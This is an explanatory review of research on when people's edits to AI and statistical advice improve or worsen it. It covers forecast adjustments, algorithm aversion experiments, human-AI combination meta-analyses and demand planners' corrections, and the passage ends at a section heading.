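# When people should edit AI-generated advice, and what their edits do to its quality and to trust

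## What editing AI advice involves and how its effects are measured

AI systems now draft much of the advice that people used to work out from scratch. A statistical program forecasts next month's sales of a medicine, a risk-scoring tool recommends cash bail or release, and a language model (a program that produces text) drafts a doctor's reply to a patient. In many of these settings, a person sees the output and may change it before anyone acts on it. Researchers in forecasting, medicine, law, economics and computer science have all studied whether these changes improve the advice, though they often use different terms.

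### Accepting, editing, overriding and rejecting

A person can accept machine advice unchanged, edit it, or reject it. An *edit* changes the advice but keeps part of it, as when a planner lowers a forecast from 100 units to 95 or a nurse deletes one sentence of a draft. An *override* is a rejection in which the person makes their own decision instead, though people can also reject a recommendation without deciding anything in its place. The options depend on the form of the advice. Numbers and text can be partly changed, but a judge can only follow or override a yes-or-no recommendation on cash bail.

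Who the advice is for also matters. An *end user* acts on the advice for their own purposes, usually without training in the field, and bears the consequences of a bad edit. A *domain professional*, such as a doctor, banker or demand planner, revises advice for a *recipient* (the patient, client or customer). In the professional's case, trust includes both the professional's trust in the machine and the recipient's trust in what the professional sends.

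The best reason to let people edit AI advice is *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the editor knows and the AI system lacks. In *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) note that managers adjust sales forecasts to account for coming events such as promotions and strikes, but also to match budget targets, to feel that they own the forecast, and because they mistake random noise for a pattern. Of these reasons, only knowledge of coming events adds information that the forecast lacks.

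*Over-reliance* means accepting machine advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting or changing machine advice that is right. Both terms describe what happened in a particular case. Over-reliance can come from *automation bias*, a tendency to follow a machine's output and stop looking for errors in it. Under-reliance can come from *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do.

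### Why three results are needed

To find out whether edits help, a researcher has to measure how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how good the AI's output is after the person edits it. Many studies don't measure the AI alone. This is a serious gap, because an improvement over the person alone can come entirely from the AI. Even if the person's edits make the AI's advice worse, the result can still be better than what the person would have produced alone.

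*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the problem with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction before answering 69%. That is 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than accepting the AI's answer every time. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over the person alone *human augmentation* and a gain over both the person alone and the AI alone *human–AI synergy*. The hotel task produced only augmentation, while the bird task produced both.

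The hotel figures also show why counts of over-reliance need careful interpretation. If a system is right 73% of the time, someone with no useful knowledge of their own does best by accepting every answer. They will still accept 27 wrong answers out of 100, and in hindsight each will look like a failure of judgement.

Sometimes nobody can observe the right answer. A court that demands cash bail never learns how the arrested person would have behaved without it, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get round part of this problem by randomising, case by case, whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. This lets them estimate the difference in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with the AI, but not either rate on its own. When they compare the AI alone with the judge,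 they can only put upper and lower bounds on the difference.

They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a risk score that uses age and criminal history to recommend cash bail or release. Seeing the recommendation did not change how often the judge misclassified people. The score alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Without the comparison to the score alone, the study would have shown only that the recommendations made no difference, and would have missed that the judge's freedom to disagree with them had some value.

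### The error rule for numbers

When the advice is a number, such as a forecast or a price, the effect of an edit on its accuracy can be calculated. Let *e* be the AI's error, its estimate minus the true value, and let *d* be the amount the person adds, which is negative for a downward adjustment. The edited estimate has an error of *e* + *d*, so the edit makes the estimate more accurate when |*e* + *d*| < |*e*|. Squaring both sides and cancelling gives *d*(*d* + 2*e*) < 0, which holds only when *d* lies between 0 and −2*e*. The adjustment must therefore have the opposite sign to the error and be less than twice its size.

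Take an AI estimate of 100 when the true value is 90, so that *e* = +10.

| Adjustment (*d*) | Edited estimate | New error (*e* + *d*) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 95 | +5 | Better: right direction, too small |
| −20 | 80 | −10 | No change in the size of the error |
| −25 | 75 | −15 | Worse: right direction, much too large |
| +5 | 105 | +15 | Worse: wrong direction |

Any cut of less than 20 improves on the original estimate, so an editor who is sure the estimate is too high but unsure by how much is better off making a small cut.

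Petropoulos and colleagues use the same idea to define a score, β, which is the adjustment divided by the gap between the true value and the machine's forecast (−*d*/*e* in the notation above). A score of 1 is a perfect correction, anything between 0 and 2 is an improvement, and a score of 2 leaves the error the same size. The adjustments of −5, −25 and +5 score 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. They scored more than 18,000 adjustments that managers had made to monthly sales forecasts for 774 pharmaceutical products, and found that only 49% improved accuracy.

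A few large mistakes can outweigh many small gains, so a count of good edits does not show whether editing helped overall. In the same data, 25.4% of the adjustments scored below −1 or above 3, meaning they more than doubled the forecast's error. The adjusted forecasts were about 2% worse than the untouched ones on a measure of average error.

Each edit changes the squared error by *d*² + 2*ed*. If a person's edits are unrelated to the machine's errors, and those errors average zero, then the second term also averages zero. That leaves only *d*², which is never negative, so such edits make the forecast worse on average, and the harm grows with the square of their size. Edits improve accuracy on average only if the editor has some idea of where the machine is wrong.

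### The weight of advice

The error rule needs the true value. A separate measure, the *weight of advice*, records only how far somebody moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the person in the example had first guessed 80, then seen the AI's 100 and settled on 95. The weight of advice is (95 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.75. A weight of 1 means the person fully accepted the advice, and a weight of 0 means they kept their first estimate, which amounts to an override. The −5 edit in the table also produced 95, but the error rule starts from the AI's number, while the weight of advice starts from the person's first estimate.

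Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, trace the measure to two 1997 papers. The participant must give an estimate, see the advice and then give a second estimate. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it does not suit people who start from the machine's draft and never form a view of their own. It improves on a questionnaire about trust by capturing what people do with advice when accuracy earns them money. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Bailey and colleagues, which found that people on average give advice substantially less weight than their own estimates.

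Giving advice a high weight does not necessarily make an estimate more accurate. If the first guess is 80, the advice is 100 and the true value is 90, a weight of 0.5 gives exactly the right answer. In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, 87 students in Osaka estimated what share of each of 30 news articles a human had written. Among those who received advice from ChatGPT, average accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.4%, slightly above the advice's own accuracy of 72.1%. The gains came mainly when participants relied on good advice.

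In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this naïve advice-weighting. It would be better to rely on the algorithm in ordinary cases and give it less weight when one has extra information. For example, a planner who always gives the software a weight of 0.75 makes the forecast slightly worse in normal months, and underuses what they know in the month when a large customer has cancelled. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, summarises Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding as people over-relying on algorithms when their own insight is worth more and under-relying when it is worth less.

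*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports broadly similar results from a large experiment. Its 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI recommendation of "over" or "under" and could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, participants barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a strong view and changed them most when it contradicted one. One model assumes that people shift a fixed share of the way towards a belief that fits the recommendation. It predicted the average answers better than a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

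*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who holds private information and may combine it imperfectly with the AI's recommendation. One of the two main factors in the model is how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. An AI that works from the same facts as its user can add little, even if the user weighs its advice perfectly.

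### Weighing edits to text

No single error measure captures the quality of edited text, so an assessment has to weigh the errors an editor catches and the context they add, such as a patient's recent change of medicine, against the errors they introduce and the time they spend. These are measured in different units, and one wrong dose matters more than a dozen clumsy sentences, so someone has to decide how serious each error is before adding anything up. Editing load, the amount of text an editor must add and remove before a draft can be sent out, measures the editor's work but is a poor guide to the quality of the result.

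Errors that an editor overlooks leave the text no worse than the original draft, but they may do more damage because the recipient can reasonably assume that a professional has checked the message. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies that compared clinicians working with language models against clinicians working alone. The quality of documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. The clinicians did not clearly save time either. Across three studies, those using language models took an average of 0.4 minutes longer, with an uncertainty of more than four minutes either way. The evidence is limited because there are so few studies, but it shows why errors should be counted separately from quality scores.

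### What pooled experiments found

The broadest early evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only studies that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Differences were measured with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by a medium-to-large margin (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

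Results varied widely around that average. In decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options, combining people and AI led to a loss (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content such as text or images, it led to a gain (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that AI can do while the person supplies the idea.

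Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This fits the bird and hotel review results. If it is right, people's changes will do harm on more tasks as AI improves, unless they have information that the AI lacks. However, the analysis covers every way of combining people and AI and does not separate edits from overrides.

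Most of those systems predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and read newer studies, all of them on generative systems. The pattern was much the same across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than 9%, had tested the AI alone, so most of them cannot show whether the human contribution improved on the AI's own work. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, but this is an association across studies that differed in many other ways.

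Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result may reflect how researchers run experiments. They reviewed the 74 papers behind it and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers during the task. A typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, without practice, and had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero). When they received explanations but no feedback, it clearly did worse (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so the comparison cannot prove that feedback caused the difference. It is still a reason not to treat the average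 loss as a fixed fact about people, since most laboratory participants never saw an outcome, while a demand planner sees actual sales every month.

Reviews limited to medicine broadly agree, though medical researchers measure different things. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, examined 140 studies and found that definitions of effectiveness varied by type of task. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, circulated by the health-information network HIFA in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI improved clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

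## Laypeople who may adjust a statistical forecast

In a well-known series of experiments, people were paid for accurate forecasts, and some were allowed to edit the forecasts of a statistical model. They had no training and saw only the facts the model had used, so there was little reason to expect their edits to improve its forecasts, and on the whole they did not. Yet people who could edit often ended up with more accurate forecasts than people who had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, because many in the second group rejected them.

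### Why people give up on a model that errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion". In their five experiments, people choosing between a statistical model and a human forecaster often picked the human, especially after seeing the model make forecasts, and even after seeing it outperform the human. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. This is a problem because no model predicts exam results or sales perfectly, so anyone who drops models for making errors will drop almost all of them.

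The 2015 finding of algorithm aversion is about people who have seen an algorithm err. Participants who had not seen the model perform mostly chose to use it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have nonetheless cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In their own six experiments, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

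It is less clear why people give more weight to a model's mistakes than to a person's. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn suggested in 1986 that people expect an algorithm to err but think a human can be perfect. Participants in the 2015 experiments also thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. If people are put off because they can't step in when a forecast looks wrong, letting them make small changes might make them more willing to use the model.

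In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (online 2016; in print in *Management Science*, 2018) tested whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts would make them more willing to use it. They knew from earlier research that people's changes often make a model's forecasts worse, but thought the gain from getting people to use the model at all might be larger.

### Predicting exam results

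The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 288 participants. Each estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school seniors on a standardised maths test (a student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of those who took it). For every student they saw nine facts, such as family background, region, favourite subject and the number of friends who were not going to college. Analysts had built a statistical model using the same nine facts about thousands of students. The researchers told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. That is a large error, since a student at the 50th percentile could easily get a forecast of 32 or 68.

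Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error over the 20 forecasts was 5 percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, and participants with an average error above 25 percentiles earned nothing. Someone who relied on the model and got its usual accuracy would have earned $2.

Each participant worked under one of four sets of rules, assigned at random. Under the first three, participants made a single choice before starting: to use the model's forecasts or their own. Those who chose their own never saw the model's forecasts.

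| Condition | What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | Use all 20 as they stood | 32% |
| Adjust by 10 | Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Change 10 | Replace any 10 of the 20 with any number | 73% |
| Use freely | See all 20 and submit any number | No choice to make |

Giving people a limited right to edit the model's forecasts more than doubled the share who used the model. Participants who could edit also made smaller errors and earned more than those who could not.

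Dietvorst and colleagues show that the no-changes group did worse because fewer of its members used the model, not because they were worse at forecasting. A later experiment with the same task allows a rough estimate of the effect. People who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, people who used the unedited model by 18.2, and people who edited it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. If 32% of a group use the unedited model and the rest trust themselves, the group's average error is about 22.5. If 76% use the edited model, it is about 19.5. If that 76% used the unedited model instead, the average error would be 19.7, so nearly all of the improvement comes from people switching to the model.

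The use-freely group also beat the no-changes group, although its members could ignore the model. Their estimates were 8.2 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's estimates. Seeing the model's number first seems to have pulled their estimates towards it. Nobody in the use-freely group had an average error above 28 percentiles.

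### How tight the limit can be

In the article's second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the limit on adjustments. They recruited 816 people online and allowed some of them to move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, others by up to 5 and others by up to 2. In these groups, 71%, 71% and 68% chose the model, differences small enough to be chance, compared with 47% of those who could not change its forecasts. Most people did not adjust as much as they were allowed to, moving the forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles on average. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was, at least within the range tested.

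A limit on the size of each edit, or *capped adjustment*, is attractive because small edits to an inaccurate model cost very little. Suppose that the model's forecast is 18 percentiles too high and an editor with no useful knowledge moves it by 5 in a random direction. The error becomes either 13 or 23, which still averages 18. The edit does harm only where the model was already closer to the truth than the size of the edit: an error of 2 becomes 3 or 7, which averages 5. (The average squared error still rises, but only slightly when the edits are small.)

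A limit on the number of edits gives no such protection. An earlier working paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey describes an experiment that the published article leaves out of its main text. Online, 1,040 people forecast how each of 20 US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The model's forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average. Only 47% of people chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 75% when they could move every forecast by up to 5 ranks and 77% when they could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. But the group that could change 10 forecasts was no more accurate than the group that could change none. It also earned clearly smaller bonuses than the group limited to 5 ranks, though the difference in their average errors was only borderline significant.

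Dietvorst and colleagues give two reasons. First, people who turned the model down despite being allowed 10 changes forecast unusually badly on their own, missing by 9.0 ranks, compared with 7.7 for those who turned down the unchangeable model. They may have been the more careless participants, left over after the careful ones accepted. Second, the people who accepted made big changes. They moved the forecasts they altered by 5.4 ranks on average, more than the model's typical error, while the capped group moved theirs by 2.4. In the exam task, people allowed 10 changes of any size moved forecasts by 12.5 percentiles, less than the model's typical error of 17.5, and did about as well as the capped group. The arithmetic of random edits fits both results, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

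Dietvorst and colleagues accept that the ranking could reverse for people with private information. For example, a demand planner who knows about a coming promotion may have good reason to make a large correction that a tight cap would block.

### After people have seen the errors

In the first two published experiments, people chose the model before they had used it. The original problem was that people abandon a model after seeing it fail, so a remedy has to work even then. In the third experiment, 818 online participants made two rounds of 10 forecasts. For the first round, they were randomly assigned to use the model's forecasts with no edits allowed, edits of up to 10 percentiles allowed, or unlimited edits allowed. They rated their satisfaction and then learned their average error and earnings. For the second round, they chose between the unedited model, their own forecasts, and one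 of the two ways of editing.

People who could edit were more satisfied than those who could not, and the cap made no difference to their satisfaction. After hearing about their errors, more than 80% of every group still chose to use the model in some form. People under the cap chose to keep editing about as often (53%) as people who had edited freely (51%). Surprisingly, 30% of the people who had been able to edit in the first round now chose to use the model unedited, against 12% of those who had never had the option to edit. Dietvorst and colleagues mention in a footnote that the people who had to use the unedited model made no forecasts of their own in the first round. They had therefore never found out how badly they would do, which may explain part of their preference for their own judgement.

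The working paper also reports that satisfaction and confidence fell after the feedback only among people who could not edit, which it presents as a sign that editing makes people more tolerant of errors. The published article moves those ratings to a supplement. Participants had also read about two other methods before giving the ratings, so a fall in satisfaction might reflect the comparison rather than the errors. Their later choices are firmer evidence.

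Accuracy in the second round depended on how far people strayed from the model.

| Method chosen for round two | Average error (percentiles) | Average distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model, unedited | 18.20 | 0 |
| Model, edited by up to 10 | 17.90 | 5.04 |
| Model, edited freely | 20.25 | 7.67 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 | 14.72 |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be chance, so capped editing did not measurably improve or worsen the model's forecasts. Participants picked their own method, so the rows may also reflect differences between the people who chose each one. The comparison between capped and free editing is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned which of the two they could choose. Those offered capped editing made smaller errors overall.

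### Share prices and bicycles

Two later experiments with other tasks also found that people were more likely to use a forecast they could adjust. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 students in Wolfsburg forecast an invented share price from four known influences plus random noise. When students could not change the forecasting program, 44% chose it. When they could move its forecasts by up to €5, on a price that averaged about €100, 69% did. As in the American experiments, they did not use their full allowance, and moved forecasts by €2.11 on average. Their edits hardly affected accuracy. The program's forecasts missed by €13.40 unedited and €13.52 edited, while students who relied on their own forecasts missed by €18.28.

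A third group could decide how heavily the program should weigh market sentiment, one of its four influences, but then had to accept its forecasts. In this group, 58% chose the program, which was not significantly more than the 44% who chose it when they had no influence. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result and that a say in the process is not enough. The data can't support that conclusion, because with only about 50 students in each group, the gap between 58% and 69% could also be chance. The students also knew that sentiment was the weakest of the four influences, so being able to change its weight may not have seemed very useful.

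In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. When participants could not change the predictions, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used each fact, on the theory that people who understand a model have less need to control it. The charts did not significantly affect accuracy or how many people chose the model (63.9% with charts, 60.2% without). However, Bohlen and colleagues calculate that confirming an accuracy effect as small as the one they saw would take well over a thousand participants.

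People who could edit freely did no worse here than those whose edits were capped. The average error was 128 bicycles in the no-changes group, 110 with the cap and 100 with free editing, and the last two did not differ significantly. This does not show that large edits are harmless, because everyone with free editing saw the model's predictions, whereas about a quarter of the capped group had turned the model down and worked without them. All three groups also had a larger average error than the model's usual 80, so most people would have done better to leave its predictions alone. Of the 280 people, 68 beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions.

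### Editing a recommendation one would have taken anyway

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same exam task, but participants chose between a recommendation from the statistical model and one from another person, and could not choose to forecast alone. More than half of the 292 participants were students at the technical university ETH Zurich. Sele and Chugunova selected the human recommendations so that they never differed from the model's by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. In one group the chosen recommendation automatically became the participant's answer, while participants in the other group could change it as much as they liked.

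People chose the model 66% of the time when they could not edit its forecasts, and the right to edit raised this by 7 percentage points. The reported p-value is 0.01, which is roughly the result of treating all 1,168 choices as independent, although each participant made four of them. If everyone had made the same choice all four times, the same difference would give a p-value of about 0.2. The correct value lies somewhere between the two, so the evidence for the increase is weaker than reported.

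They are also far fewer than the 44 points between the no-changes and adjust-by-10 groups in the first exam experiment. One likely reason is that much of what looks like algorithm aversion is a reluctance to hand one's judgement over to anyone, and in Zurich both options meant relying on somebody or something else. A supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with about 2,000 people, further supports this. Permission to make small changes raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts by almost as much, from 21% to 41%.

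Because the two sources in Zurich were equally accurate, choosing the model more often could not improve anyone's forecasts. Any difference in accuracy therefore came from the edits, which made the forecasts worse. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, and the average error was 18.0 percentiles with editing and 17.4 without it (p = 0.04). Participants were still more confident in the forecasts they submitted when they could edit, at 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 41 when they could not.

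The edits reduced accuracy only slightly. Participants also edited the worst recommendations less often and by less, which is more worrying because laws that require human oversight of automated decisions rest partly on the hope that a person will catch the worst mistakes. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, against 64% of the rest. Their changes to the worst quarter were also smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). They were not necessarily careless, because a student whose result the model badly misjudges often has a misleading profile, and participants had only the same profile to go on. They also received no feedback that could teach them where the model went wrong.

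### When higher uptake is worth the cost

Dietvorst and colleagues end with a bargain: people's edits often make the forecasts worse, but it may be worth accepting this so that people make less error overall. Whether the bargain is a good one depends on how many people would have used the model without it. Let *h* be the average error of people who rely on themselves, *m* the error of the unedited model, and *c* the error that edits add to it. Let *u*₀ be the share of people who use the model when they cannot edit it, and *u*₁ the share when they can. Editing rights then reduce the average error of the whole group only if

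*c* < (*h* − *m*) × (1 − *u*₀/*u*₁)

In the exam task, *h* − *m* was about 6.3 percentiles. With the first experiment's rise in uptake from 32% to 76%, edits could add up to 3.6 percentiles of error and still be worth allowing. Free editing added about 2, so it would be worthwhile. With the second experiment's rise from 47% to about 70%, the limit falls to 2.1. Free editing then roughly breaks even, while capped editing, which added no measurable error, is still worthwhile. With a rise from 66% to 73%, as in Zurich, the limit would be only 0.6. If everyone would use the model anyway, *u*₀ equals *u*₁ and the limit is zero, so uptake can't justify edits that add any error.

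Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment directly tested that last case. In its first round, nobody could refuse the model. People who had to use it unedited were the most accurate, and those who could edit freely did significantly worse and earned slightly less. The group whose edits were capped fell in between and was not clearly different from either.

Many people are already in a similar position, because their software shows them its answer unasked. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people put a weight of 0.65 on advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 on a human expert's, though the margins of error overlap widely. Other measures can raise uptake without letting people edit the forecast. In five experiments with 1,167 people, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that participants used an algorithm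 more when it was labelled as "learning". *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) found that telling people how accurate each kind of forecast is can cancel the effect of feedback on which one they choose.

Some reluctance to take advice remains, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave members of the American public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point advice on identifying aircraft. Both groups rejected about 45% of correct advice and accepted a smaller share of wrong advice. Some people also have good reason to trust themselves. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. Over a short series of decisions, some people will manage this by luck, and anyone deciding who may edit would need to identify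 the skilled people in advance.

People who had to use the model unedited were the least satisfied, and Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees in that position may push for a change. An organisation that expects such resistance could allow very small edits. When edits were capped at 2 percentiles, 68% of participants were willing to use the model, compared with fewer than half when they couldn't edit it. The cap also meant that no edit could add more than 2 percentiles to a forecast's error.

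## Demand planners who adjust company forecasts

The people who edited exam forecasts in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had only the facts the model had already used. Demand planners, who forecast how much of each product a company will sell, often have more information. They may know that a supermarket is about to run a promotion or that a large customer has left, when the company's software has no record of either. If private information makes edits worthwhile, planners' edits should improve the software's forecasts.

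### The routine

Software produces a first forecast for each product from its past sales, usually with a simple method such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales more weight than old ones. Planners then review the forecast with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. They look at promotion plans, stock levels, weather forecasts and recent errors, and agree on a final forecast, which helps the company decide how much to make or order.

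Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their meetings. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

On average, planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts. That average evidently excludes the retailer, whose four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week and changed about 8% of them. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, reports that planners adjusted 61% to 92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers but 19% overall, because most of the forecasts came from the retailer.

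The manufacturers' adjustments improved accuracy modestly, lowering the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. (This measure is the average size of the forecast errors, whether too high or too low, with each error taken as a percentage of actual sales.) *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, also reports that adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies.

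### Upward and downward adjustments

The 3.6-point gain is the balance of a large loss and a larger gain, as the working paper's figures for the three manufacturers show.

| Direction of adjustment | Number | Average error of the software's forecast | Average error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |

Fildes and Goodwin calculate that planners would have cut the error by more than 20 points if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones. That figure matches the gain on the downward-adjusted forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, including the upward adjustments that the ban would have prevented, the gain is about 9 points, still more than double what the planners achieved.

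The most damaging upward adjustments raised forecasts that were already too high. In Fildes and Goodwin's example, a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650, but actual sales turn out to be 580. The adjustment increases the error from 20 units to 70, or from about 3% of sales to 12%. Any cut of less than 40 units would have improved the forecast. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were of this kind, and Fildes and Goodwin estimate that eliminating half of them would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points.

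One proposed explanation for wrong-direction adjustments is optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Alternatively, planners may have been right about a promotion's effect but expected it too early. If so, the next month's adjustment should usually have been in the right direction. The working paper finds that after a wrong-direction adjustment, 33% of the manufacturers' next adjustments were also in the wrong direction, about the usual rate.

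When planners cut forecasts, they tended to cut too little, but a cut that is too small still reduces the error. Planners also can't cut a forecast by more than its full amount, since sales can't fall below zero, but they can raise it without limit.

The average error makes upward adjustments look somewhat worse than they were. A forecast that is too low can be at most 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any amount, so a few very high forecasts can dominate the average. The median error, which extreme cases hardly affect, fell from 20.2% to 17.6% for upward adjustments and from 20.7% to 15.7% for downward ones. Downward adjustments did better on both measures, but only the average suggests that upward ones did harm overall. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that many common error measures are unsuited to judging adjustments like these.

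### Large and small adjustments

Large adjustments helped more than small ones. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments of above-median size went in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. They suggest that planners make small changes when they are unsure, or just to show that they have looked at the forecast.

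Large edits tended to be the helpful ones among planners but the harmful ones among laypeople. Capped adjustment would therefore suit planners poorly, since it would block the changes most likely to rest on real knowledge.

A rule against small changes would save planners' time, which is Fildes and Goodwin's main argument for it, but a test in the working paper gives no reason to expect better forecasts. Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smallest half of the adjustments in the most recent part of their data, and the manufacturers' average errors went up. The cancelled changes included many small, worthwhile cuts to forecasts.

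### The retailer's stock levels

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average forecast error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. When Fildes and Goodwin looked into why a major company would put so much effort into adjustments that made its forecasts less accurate, they found that the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed rather than predicting sales.

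Suppose a product is most likely to sell 500 units a week, but sales vary. A retailer that stocks 500 will run out in about half of all weeks, so its planners might raise the figure to 550, which would be enough for all but the busiest weeks. That may be the right amount to stock, even though it is usually too high as a prediction of sales.

Fildes and Goodwin accept that their error measure was unfair to these planners, but they still found serious problems. The planners called their figures "forecasts", so other managers could easily mistake them for the most likely level of sales. Nobody had worked out what risk of running out of stock was acceptable, or checked whether the adjustments led to too much stock or too little. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then allowing for the costs of overstocking and understocking.

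Planners find it hard to keep their demand forecasts separate from the company's service-level target (the intended chance of having enough stock to meet demand). *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which forecasters raised their predictions when they knew the target, even though they were told to predict the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy. In the paper's new experiment with 313 participants, mostly experienced forecasters, the tendency to forecast too high under a high target was stronger during promotions.

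The retailer's software was also poor. Where planners lowered its forecasts, they reduced the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but assuming that sales would match the latest week's figure would have given an error of 24.5%. Some of the value that planners seem to add may come from correcting bad forecasts that better software would not make.

### Correcting the planners' bias

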